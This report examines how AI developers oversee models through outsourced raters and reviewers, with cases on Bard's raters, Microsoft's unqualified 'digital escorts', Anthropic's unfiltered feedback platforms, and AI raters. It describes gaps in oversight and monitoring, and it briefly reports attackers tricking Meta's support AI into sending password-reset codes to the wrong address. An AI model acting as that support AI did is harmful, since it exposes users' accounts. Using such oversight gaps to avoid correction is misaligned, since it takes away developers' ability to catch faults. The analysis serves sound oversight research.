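A single reviewer also sees too few conversations to recognize a rare fault as a pattern. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Suppose each has one conversation a week, and 500 contractors each read 50 conversations a day, chosen at random. They would read about one conversation in 5,000. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would affect nearly 1,300 users a day, and the contractors as a group would see it every four days or so. But any one contractor would see it about once in 2,000 working days, or eight years, and would probably take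 it for a fluke. Only someone who collected reports from all 500 could see that it kept happening. An automatic filter that selects suspicious conversations would help, but only with faults its designers thought of.

### Where a warning can stop

Suppose a vendor's reviewer reads a conversation in which a chatbot told someone to double their dose of a heart drug. Five things have to happen before the warning does any good:

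1. The reviewer recognizes the advice as a fault that needs more than a low score.
2. The reviewer tells someone, usually a team leader at the vendor.
3. The vendor tells its contact at the developer.
4. The contact, who may manage the data project and have nothing to do with safety, tells the people who can change the model.
5. Those people act.

If each of the five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, about a third of warnings will get through. A developer's own employee who can write directly to the safety team skips steps three and four, so about half of their warnings will get through. The 80 percent figure is invented, but extra handovers lose warnings even when everyone means well.

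A warning is more likely to reach the client if several reviewers report the same fault. If three independent warnings each have a one-in-three chance of getting through, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one will. But if the vendor has told its team leaders not to bother the client, the team leaders will stop all three.

Warnings can fail at the first step because reviewers don't know what their work is for. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) obtained the guidelines for people who rated Bard, the chatbot that Google later replaced with Gemini. Raters had to watch for misleading information but did not need to do "a rigorous fact check". The guidelines described the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film in one example answer as a minor error. Google told Alba that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating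 tone or presentation instead.

Many reviewers also have no named contact. The Bard raters told Alba that they could communicate with Google only through a comments field on each task and didn't know where their feedback went. One rater received an answer that began with a phrase typical of OpenAI's GPT-4, which might have meant that Google's data contained another company's output. Google told Alba that it had not trained Bard on ChatGPT data, but raters had nobody to ask. A comments field can work if someone reads it and replies, but raters have little reason to keep writing if nobody does.

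Some reviewers don't know who the client is. Managers never told Katya, the Mercor contractor, who hers was. If Mercor had ignored a warning from her, she could not have taken it to the client, and a regulator would have learned little from a complaint without the name of the company or the model.

Confidentiality terms make it harder for contractors to take a warning to the press or a regulator. The contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. OpenAI has a good reason for some secrecy, since its contractors read people's private conversations. But contractors who have signed a broad confidentiality agreement may not know whether it allows them to report to a regulator, and a lawyer's advice could cost more than the project pays.

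Fear of losing work can stop a warning at the second step, much as it seems to make some temps reluctant to refuse unsafe tasks. Alba describes Accenture workers in the United States who wrote creative answers for Bard until their employer briefly reassigned them to obscene and graphic prompts. After one of them complained to Accenture's human resources department, the US team's project ended abruptly, while some colleagues in Manila continued to work on Bard. The complaint may not have been the reason, but the other workers had grounds to wonder whether it was.

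### The Appen letter to Congress

Ed Stackhouse tried to avoid all of these obstacles by writing to Congress. He had about ten years' experience as a Google rater and worked for Appen, then one of Google's vendors. In a May 2023 letter to a Senate hearing on AI, he wrote that the pace required of raters could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Documents that Alba saw included deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer.

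On May 31, Appen dismissed about six raters, including Stackhouse. It cited "business conditions", though the workers said it had just offered them bonuses to work longer hours. According to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), the raters received an unsigned non-disclosure agreement minutes before they lost their jobs.

On June 14, the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organize, alleging retaliation and naming Google and Appen as joint employers. Nine days later, Appen told the raters that they would get their jobs back with back pay. One of them, Michelle Curtis, said she would not have been reinstated if she had acted alone. Because Appen reversed the dismissals so quickly, the case produced no ruling on whether they were illegal or whether Google was responsible.

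Google told Alba that it was "simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that the dispute was between them and Appen. That is a poor answer to a warning about Bard, because Google, not Appen, could change Bard, though it may be a fair answer about who dismissed the workers. Google separately defended its testing.

The letter did get political attention. In September 2023, Stackhouse traveled from North Carolina to Washington to tell lawmakers, "don't trust Google, trust Google workers" (Stackhouse, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse*, 2023). The same day, members of Congress wrote to nine companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI, about their treatment of data workers (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). Any effect on the pace of rating is harder to find, since GlobalLogic's raters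 were making the same complaint about Gemini two years later.

In January 2024, Google told Appen that it would end all its contracts with the company on March 19. Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) estimated that this would affect at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada. Appen said in a filing that it had no advance notice, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. Nothing links the decision to the letter, and a large company would be unlikely to drop a major supplier over six raters. Still, getting reinstated at a vendor protects raters less when the client can end the whole project.

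### Microsoft's digital escorts

Stackhouse believed that raters could spot Bard's faults if they had enough time. Some overseers can't spot faults even with enough time, because the people or systems they watch know much more than they do. In 2025, ProPublica described such an arrangement at Microsoft, which maintains cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The work involved engineers rather than AI models, but a contractor who has to approve code from a model that programs better than they do is in a similar position.

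The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, and many of Microsoft's engineers are not. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered commands for these engineers. An engineer in China would ask to do maintenance, and an escort would join the engineer in a video meeting. The engineer then sent commands, which the escort copied into the government's system.

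Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied many of the escorts, advertised the job in January 2025 at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and the advertisement listed particular technical skills as "nice to have". Federal guidelines for maintenance in restricted offices recommend that escorts be "technically qualified". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea".

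Microsoft said it trained the escorts and had other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal approval process. Erickson thought the escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and to provide "a recording and a witness" if something went wrong. ProPublica did not find that any engineer had attacked the system, but it noted that such an attack would be hard to detect. The case is good evidence that the escorts could not judge what they were approving, but it does not show that their mistakes caused harm.

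People at several levels saw the problem and raised it:

| Who raised the concern | Whom they told | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Microsoft employee involved in cybersecurity strategy | The managers behind the plan, before it began | The managers dismissed it, by the employee's account |
| A project manager who helped to hire the first escorts | A counterpart at Microsoft | Microsoft went ahead |
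| An escort at Insight Global | Microsoft and Insight Global's lawyers, over several years | Microsoft thanked the escort, and Insight Global said it would take the concerns under advisement |
| Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor | A Defense Department hotline and members of Congress, in 2024 | An inspector general's office interviewed Schiller, closed the case and referred the matter to management |

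The Insight Global escort knew whom to write to and kept writing, despite fearing professional consequences for speaking publicly, but Microsoft carried on after receiving the warnings. Being an employee didn't help the person in the first row, who told ProPublica that "people who got in the way of scaling up did not stay". Microsoft persisted partly because of cost. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with the government, said that using only US citizens would have made the cloud service too expensive.

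Publicity brought change much faster. ProPublica published its article on a Tuesday, and by Friday Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. The department then sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and began an investigation. In September 2025, the department banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by other foreign engineers.

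The government might have acted earlier if it had understood the arrangement. Microsoft said it had disclosed the use of escorts, but a security plan ProPublica later obtained did not mention foreign engineers. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, said, "I probably should have known about this." A developer could be in Sherman's position if its vendor describes a review process accurately but leaves out that the reviewers don't understand what they are reviewing.

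### Anthropic's human-feedback platforms

In 2026, Anthropic found a different gap, in its oversight of its own contractors. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that the platforms where people give feedback on its models had lacked safety filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters were missing from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

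The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models, and that there were about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic left vetting to its vendors, many of which did not screen people well enough for that kind of access.

Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from planned red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful touched on knowledge that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public. That conclusion depends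 partly on the model's search, since staff would not have read a harmful conversation that the model missed.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as very low. In the August report, it acknowledged that the February one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed the February rating to low. Anthropic also raised its separate rating for the risk that its models themselves behave dangerously, but for reasons unrelated to contractors.

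Anthropic's staff may have overlooked the platforms because they thought of them as part of the safety work and forgot that the people looking for a model's faults there were also users of the model. If so, the mistake was made by Anthropic's own employees, who had secure jobs and good access. Outsourcing probably made it more serious by giving tens of thousands of people access without Anthropic vetting them itself.

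The contractors were badly placed to warn anyone. A red-teamer who gets a dangerous answer normally records a successful attack and moves on. To report a missing filter, the red-teamer would have to know that one should have blocked the answer, and developers rarely tell contractors which safeguards should be running.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had gained access to models that were not part of their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The access had been open for several weeks, and neither Anthropic nor the vendors had noticed. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had taken a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or reached customer data. The quick response suggests that a warning can be very effective once the company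 receives it.

Neither incident is strong evidence about whether contractors judge answers well. The missing filters were Anthropic's failure, and the unauthorized access involved a few people out of tens of thousands. Whether a contractor followed the rules also doesn't show how accurately they rated the model. The incidents are much better evidence that a developer can misjudge its own oversight system. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and said it published the findings partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. Other developers may have similar gaps that they haven't found or disclosed.

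### Whistleblower and competence laws

A contractor who can't get a warning through the vendor may consider going to a regulator. Whether the law protects them depends on where they work, their contract and what they report. The table covers the main laws in the United States and the European Union.

| Law | Does it cover contractors? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Labor Relations Act | Vendors' employees, but not independent contractors | Acting together over pay and working conditions |
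| California's SB 53 | It has no provision for them | Reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, including the self-employed and suppliers' workers | Reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields |
| EU AI Act, rules on human oversight | Yes, if an organization assigns them to oversee a high-risk system | Competence, training, authority and support |

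The Appen raters relied on the first of these laws, which suited them because they were employees, acted as a group, and linked Bard's faults to their working conditions in their letter. A rater who wrote alone, and only about Bard's faults, would have had a much weaker claim. The NLRB can order a company to reinstate workers with back pay or to change a policy, but it can't impose punitive damages (Fortune, 2025). The board had also ruled that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was a joint employer of some other contract staff and had to negotiate with them. Alphabet refused and was challenging the ruling in federal court in early 2025.

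SB 53, a law written for AI developers that took effect in January 2026, protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. The danger must be specific and substantial and must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The protections also cover reports of violations of the act itself. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

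A Project Lily reviewer would probably fail both tests. The reviewer works for an outside company, and a chatbot that flatters a lonely user is not a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A contractor who red-teams a model for biological dangers has a stronger case on subject matter, but would still need to persuade a court that they counted as an employee. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have explicitly protected contractors and subcontractors who helped assess the most serious risks. SB 53 lets any member of the public, including a contractor, report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it doesn't protect the contractor from losing the work afterward.

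EU law gives outsourced workers much more protection. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects self-employed people and anyone who works under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. Companies can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights. Workers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they can report to a public authority without first telling the vendor. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the act. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025.

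The directive leaves some of the earlier obstacles in place. Larger companies must have an internal channel for their own workers, but can choose whether to open it to their suppliers' workers. A vendor's rater may therefore have a legal right to write to a regulator but no way to reach the developer's safety team. The directive protects workers who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or an authority's failure to act in time. A chatbot's bad medical advice may not break any law the directive covers. And a rater in Nairobi or Manila would probably struggle to enforce European rights against a local vendor.

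Whistleblower laws help people who have already noticed something wrong. The AI Act is also meant to ensure that overseers can notice problems. Organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring and credit-scoring systems, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, whether or not they are employees. Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them.

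Microsoft's escorts would have struggled to meet this standard. They had some authority, since they could end a session, but many lacked the competence to know when to do so. Most of the raters and reviewers who work for AI developers, however, fall outside the rule, because a general chatbot is not automatically high-risk and the people who score its answers for training are not usually assigned to oversee its use. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like those used in hiring.

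A weaker but broader duty in the AI Act has applied since February 2025. Companies that develop or use AI systems must take steps to give their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, enough understanding of AI for the work. The duty can cover contractors, but it sets no minimum training and gives nobody the authority to stop a system. The Commission has proposed replacing it with a duty on governments to encourage such training.

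## Whether direct hiring, better contracts or AI raters would improve oversight

A developer with doubts about its outsourced raters can hire raters itself, negotiate better terms for them through a vendor, or give more of the rating to AI. Companies have tried all three, but seldom in a way that lets anyone measure the results. The table compares each option with ordinary vendor or platform work. The accuracy and cost rows draw on some numerical data, but the honesty and escalation rows are mostly inferred.

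| | Direct hiring | Better contracts | AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Well above a typical crowd's, perhaps slightly above a well-trained one's | Unmeasured | High on clear criteria, lower on tone and culture |
| Coverage | Narrower, unless the team is large | About the same | Vast numbers of outputs, but mainly the faults that the criteria describe |
| Honesty | Less reason to rush, if targets are reasonable | Less reason to rush or to hide AI use, if jobs last | No fear of dismissal, but mistakes shared with other models |
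| Escalation | Fewer handovers | Better if workers can contact the developer | Instant for expected faults, if a person reads the alerts |
| Cost | Many times a typical crowd's, but competitive for experts who stay busy | Somewhat higher | Far lower per judgment |

### Tesla and xAI hire their own annotators

Around 2017, Tesla relied on an outside business to label the video from its cars. It then moved the work in-house and built a team of more than 1,000 people. According to McFarland in *Tesla's layoffs hit Autopilot team as AI develops*, Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla, described the move as critical to improving the quality of its data. Karpathy wasn't selling labeling services, so his account is more credible than a vendor's, but he gave no error rates that outsiders could check. Tesla's labeling software was also improving over the same years, so the comparison is confounded,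 as are most studies of annotation quality.

The new jobs were not especially secure. In June 2022, Tesla closed its office in San Mateo, California, and laid off about 200 people who worked on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Fortune (2022) reported that most were hourly workers and many were annotators. A week earlier, Elon Musk had said that Tesla would cut salaried staff but add hourly jobs. One supervisor who lost her job wrote on social media that Tesla had promoted her twice in a year.

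Tesla automated part of the work, and one of its directors said in 2021 that software had labeled 10,000 video clips in a week, which would have taken people several months. The company also kept expanding its labeling team in Buffalo, New York, where the same job paid less per hour, according to a source cited by InsideEVs. Some of the pressure on pay and conditions that the lead-firm argument attributes to outsourcing therefore also existed inside Tesla.

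Musk's AI company, xAI, also employed its own annotators, whom it called AI tutors. In September 2025 it had about 1,500 of them and laid off at least 500 one Friday night, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) reports that the company told them by email that it was shrinking its team of generalists. xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended on November 30, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, so in-house jobs can also be temporary.

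xAI wanted specialists instead. From the start of 2026 it recruited accountants, scientists and even comedians to train its chatbot, Grok, but by June it had paused that hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Days later it replaced the head of the team, which by then included hundreds of experts (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026)). A tutor who stayed through all this would have had little more stability than a rater at GlobalLogic. xAI does not seem to have published anything that would show whether its ratings improved.

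### Meta's drafted engineers

Meta's Applied AI unit, set up in March 2026, is the largest recent case. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, reported that Meta had moved 30 to 50 percent of the engineers on its core product, infrastructure and security teams into labeling and human feedback. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* reported that Meta gave the engineers no choice and that they began calling themselves draftees.

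Nobody has published a measure of the quality of these engineers' ratings, but there are reasons to doubt that direct employment was enough to make them careful. One employee said, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden." Some managers had close to 50 people reporting to them, whereas the annotation companies that did well on surgical images put annotators in small teams under an experienced colleague. By September, Meta was asking some people in the unit to become managers again, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026).

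The transfers also took people away from other kinds of oversight. On May 30, attackers took over many Instagram accounts, reportedly by tricking Meta's support AI into sending password-reset codes to the wrong address. Meta's security teams had lost many people to reassignment and were unprepared. A full team might not have prevented the attack, but a developer that reassigns its own staff to rate future models can leave fewer people watching the models already in use.

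Meta's employees were much freer to complain than most contractors. In April, the company began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train AI agents, and about 1,600 people signed a petition against it (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). By early June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and request exemptions. Its chief technology officer called the company's reorganization "atrocious", and Mark Zuckerberg admitted mistakes. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes the wider overhaul as unraveling after employees rebelled and the technology disappointed.

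Meta responded quickly when its staff protested about their own conditions, whereas the Appen raters who complained about Bard lost their jobs and got them back only after their union filed charges. This contrast suggests that direct hiring could make people less afraid to speak up. But there is no evidence that Meta would respond as quickly to a warning about a model.

NDTV's *Leaked audio allegedly features Zuckerberg defending employee-monitoring software at Meta* describes a recording in which he allegedly suggests that Meta's engineers are a better source of training data than contractors, though NDTV could not confirm that the audio was real. The remark concerns models that learn by watching people work, and an engineer whose work is worth imitating may still be a poor judge of medical advice.

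### What a permanent team can cover

Vendors say that in-house labeling has disappointed. Sacra's *Vetted Participants Drive AI Safety* quotes Jemma White, the chief operating officer of Prolific, as saying that it "hasn't been as successful as expected" because of quality. Prolific sells the alternative, and independent confirmation is hard to find. Karpathy's account suggests the opposite, and the reports from Meta cover morale and management, not error rates.

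Another customer's experience is ambiguous because it changed vendors and gained a way to label data in-house at the same time. Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, was unimpressed by Scale AI's labels, which a Dexterity engineer said seemed almost AI-generated. The Information reported that Dexterity switched to Segments, which sends much of its labeling to smaller companies but also offers software that lets Dexterity's employees label images themselves.

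White's claim is more plausible if it is about covering many languages and specialties. Whitehouse and colleagues collected ratings in 47 language varieties. A developer that wanted three permanent raters for each, so that two could outvote one who made a mistake, would need 141 people, plus specialists such as pharmacists and tax lawyers.

Employing specialists directly is also expensive unless the developer can keep them busy. Brendan Foody said in September 2025 that Mercor paid its contractors an average of $95 an hour, according to Business Insider. If that is two-thirds of what Mercor's clients pay, they pay about $142 an hour. A developer that hired the same person at the same wage would pay about $124 an hour if taxes and benefits added 30 percent. Hiring would then be cheaper than using Mercor only if the developer had useful work for at least 87 percent of the hours it paid for.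 A full-time pharmacist needed only one day a week would cost almost $620 per useful hour.

Pay varies widely around the average, and Mercor has also offered $16 an hour on one project. Direct hiring would probably cost far more. At Microsoft, labels from employees cost eight times as much as those from typical crowd workers.

Sacra's *Labs Internalize Data Operations* argues that AI labs bring the easiest work in-house first, which leaves vendors with scarce expertise and unusually hard tasks. This is a sensible way to save money, but the reverse may be better for oversight, because carelessness is most difficult to detect on hard tasks, and those are also the tasks where flat pay works better in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A developer could instead employ people for the difficult judgments it needs every day and use contractors for rare languages and professions.

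### A fair-work vendor under price pressure

Better contracts would avoid the coverage problem, because a developer could keep its large outside workforce. Sama, the East African annotation company, should be a favorable case for this approach. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a nonprofit to give dignified work to very poor people. It later became a for-profit company but still advertised living wages and secure jobs.

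For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three of Sama's centers in Kenya and Uganda and conducted 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama had volunteered for the study and arranged most of the interviews, so the sample probably did not overrepresent its critics. The researchers also spoke to current and former workers whom Sama had not chosen.

Senior managers said most employees might have yearly contracts, but most of the workers said theirs lasted one or three months, and some had contracts as short as a week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. One Kenyan payslip showed base pay of 23,805 shillings a month, 13 percent below the living wage that Sama had calculated for its own staff. Workers who missed their targets sometimes worked unpaid hours to catch up.

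Muldoon and colleagues attribute much of this to competition. Clients can move a contract across the world for a small saving, and they generally care more about cost and quality than about working conditions. Sama seems to have been one of the better employers in its region, and a senior manager estimated that its wages were 10 to 15 percent above the market rate. So even a developer that chose the vendor with the best reputation would have been relying on people who feared for their jobs.

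In response to criticism from Fairwork, a research project that studies companies and scores them on working conditions, Sama raised base pay to its living wage, made 12 months the standard contract, stopped using screen-monitoring software and set up systems to eliminate unpaid overtime. Its Fairwork score rose from 0 to 5 out of 10 in the second half of 2023. Some of the good conditions Fairwork had seen before these changes existed because clients had asked for them, which suggests that a developer can improve its raters' jobs without employing them directly.

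The study did not measure whether better jobs led to better labels. Sama was already tracking its workers' accuracy, so it could have compared error rates before and after it lengthened the contracts, although pay and monitoring changed at about the same time, which would have made the effect of the contracts hard to isolate. Longer contracts may also not be enough to make people speak up, since the Kenyan worker who in 2026 recalled a threat over the leak about Meta's glasses worked for Sama.

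### Sourcing standards and the Platform Work Directive

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published guidance in 2021 on buying data work responsibly. As Muldoon and colleagues summarize it, companies should choose vendors ethically, design tasks with workers' interests in mind, set appropriate pay, check quality and communicate directly with workers. Direct communication matters most when workers need to escalate a problem, since it would have given the Bard raters someone to ask about a suspicious answer. But the guidance is voluntary. Sama publicized its work with the Partnership on AI while many Sama workers had contracts of three months or less.

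The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is legally binding and gave member states until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. For self-employed workers as well as employees, a person rather than software must make any decision to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons and review the decision if the worker asks. The directive covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides, including work done through an intermediary.

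If the Venezuelan worker whose account vanished without explanation had lived in Spain, these rules would have helped him. The rules may conflict with the practice on OpenAI projects of not telling contractors why reviewers suspect them of using AI.

The directive is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on labels. If a country misses the deadline, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform until the national law takes effect. The directive applies only to work done in the EU, which excludes raters in Nairobi and Manila. A platform might respond by taking on fewer Europeans, which would reduce its clients' coverage of European languages.

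For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Cruxên and colleagues invited journalists and activists to workshops to label news about gender-related violence and discuss their interpretations with each other. Such discussions could expose flaws in the instructions that a platform worker would be afraid to mention. But they would be hard to organize for tens of thousands of raters, and the workshop participants already cared about the subject.

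### Safety-minded trainers

Another proposal would change who the raters are or what they know, without changing their contracts. In one version, people who worry about AI safety would take annotation jobs. In another, campaigners would advertise on websites where annotators gather, offering short guides to how raters' choices affect a model. A rater might learn to notice, for example, that the more detailed of two answers about pesticides also explains how to poison someone.

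Adding a small share of safety-minded people to the rating workforce would probably have little effect on ordinary ratings. Suppose 1,000 of them made up 2 percent of a workforce of 50,000 and always chose the more cautious answer, while everyone else split evenly. The cautious answer's share would rise from 50 to 51 percent. The same people would have more influence as red-teamers, because only one person has to think of an attack.

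Training thousands of existing raters could have a larger effect, but if the training were mistaken, they would make the same errors, which the developer's agreement scores could not detect. Raters who followed the training when it contradicted the developer's guidelines might also fail quality checks. A developer could avoid both problems by putting the training in its own guidelines.

A public campaign's effect on ratings would be hard to verify, but a small experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give the guide to a random half of a few hundred crowdworkers, then count how many dangerous answers each half caught and how many harmless ones it rejected.

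Nobody seems to have shown that fair-work terms, sourcing guidance, the directive or safety-minded trainers change label quality. Among cheap improvements, clear instructions still have the best experimental evidence, which comes from Laux and colleagues.

### How an AI rater applies written criteria

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A pharmacist writes four criteria for judging the answer and gives each a number of points:

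- Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding: +5
- Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first: +3
- Suggests a safer painkiller to ask about: +2
- Says that an occasional dose is harmless: −6

The developer shows the AI rater the question, the chatbot's answer and one criterion, and asks whether the answer meets it. The developer repeats this for each criterion, then a program adds up the points and divides them by ten, the maximum an answer can earn. An answer that gives the warning and the advice, but then says an occasional dose is harmless, scores (5 + 3 − 6) / 10, or 0.2.

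If the AI rater overlooks the false reassurance, the answer scores 0.8. A better rater would fix that. But if the pharmacist never thought of the fourth criterion, even a perfect rater would give the answer 0.8, and training would not discourage the reassurance, however many answers the AI rater scored.

People therefore still have to write the criteria, check the AI rater's decisions, and judge new cases that the criteria don't cover. Checking takes far fewer human judgments than rating everything by hand. If an AI rater agrees with careful people about 90 percent of the time, a developer needs about 860 human judgments to estimate that rate to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence. That number is about the same whether the AI rater has scored a million answers or a billion.

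A developer needs a separate sample of human judgments for each setting in which the AI rater might behave differently. Checking all 47 language varieties that Whitehouse and colleagues studied would take about 40,000 human judgments. With AI raters, the amount of human work depends on the variety of settings instead of the number of answers, so developers would still need workers who together cover a wide range of settings.

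### How well AI raters match people

AI raters can match experts when experts have written the criteria. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) presents a test of medical advice with criteria written by 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations. When GPT-4.1, the AI rater, and physicians judged whether answers met a set of shared criteria, the model matched the physicians' judgments better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. The comparison measures agreement with physicians, so it would not reveal a mistake that most of them share.

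AI raters had more trouble judging tone and culture. In 2025, Whitehouse and colleagues tested them on the same kind of scoring as their human annotators. The AI raters did better when they were given the detailed rubrics and when they compared answers side by side. They still did worse than people, but training them on the task narrowed the gap. Developers now have much stronger models than those used in either study, so current AI raters are probably more accurate, but a developer would have to check them against humans again to know.

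Using several AI raters adds less protection than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A company that uses one of its own models to rate another may miss faults the two models share.

AI raters' greatest advantage is in monitoring, where people can read only a tiny sample. Anthropic had a model search the roughly 133 million exchanges on its human-feedback platforms. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person about 1,100 years of full-time work. A developer would still need people to read a sample of what the model did not flag.

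### The contractors behind an AI rater

Proponents of automation are probably right that, as AI raters take over, contracts will matter less for people whose job is to choose the better of two routine answers. But outsourced workers also write the rating criteria, supply training data for AI raters and check their decisions, and a mistake in any of these tasks can affect every answer the AI rater scores.

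The quality of the criteria that contractors write, for example, is hard to measure. A contractor like Katya, who spent hours on each task, could save time by listing only the obvious requirements or by asking a chatbot for a list. Either list might look thorough to a reviewer. If a chatbot wrote it, the developer would wrongly believe that a pharmacist had set the standard for its medical answers.

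Contractors' labels can also make an AI rater better or worse. In the project on modern slavery reports, hired annotators' labels helped a small model beat GPT-4o. But a model trained on such labels can learn the annotators' shared mistakes, such as regularly overlooking a certain kind of sentence.

Careless checking could hide such problems. Suppose an AI rater agrees with careful people 85 percent of the time, but a third of the human checks come from contractors who secretly copy their answers from a similar model and so always agree with the rater. The measured agreement would be 90 percent. The developer would think the rater makes a third fewer mistakes than it does, and might give it work it should not have.

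Automation makes direct hiring more affordable. A developer would struggle to employ 30,000 raters, but it could employ 300 people to write and check criteria. At $250,000 each, they would cost $75 million a year, less than 4 percent of Mercor's annualized revenue in June 2026. They could not know every language and profession, but they could review the criteria that outside specialists write, and specialists could contact them about faults that the criteria leave out.
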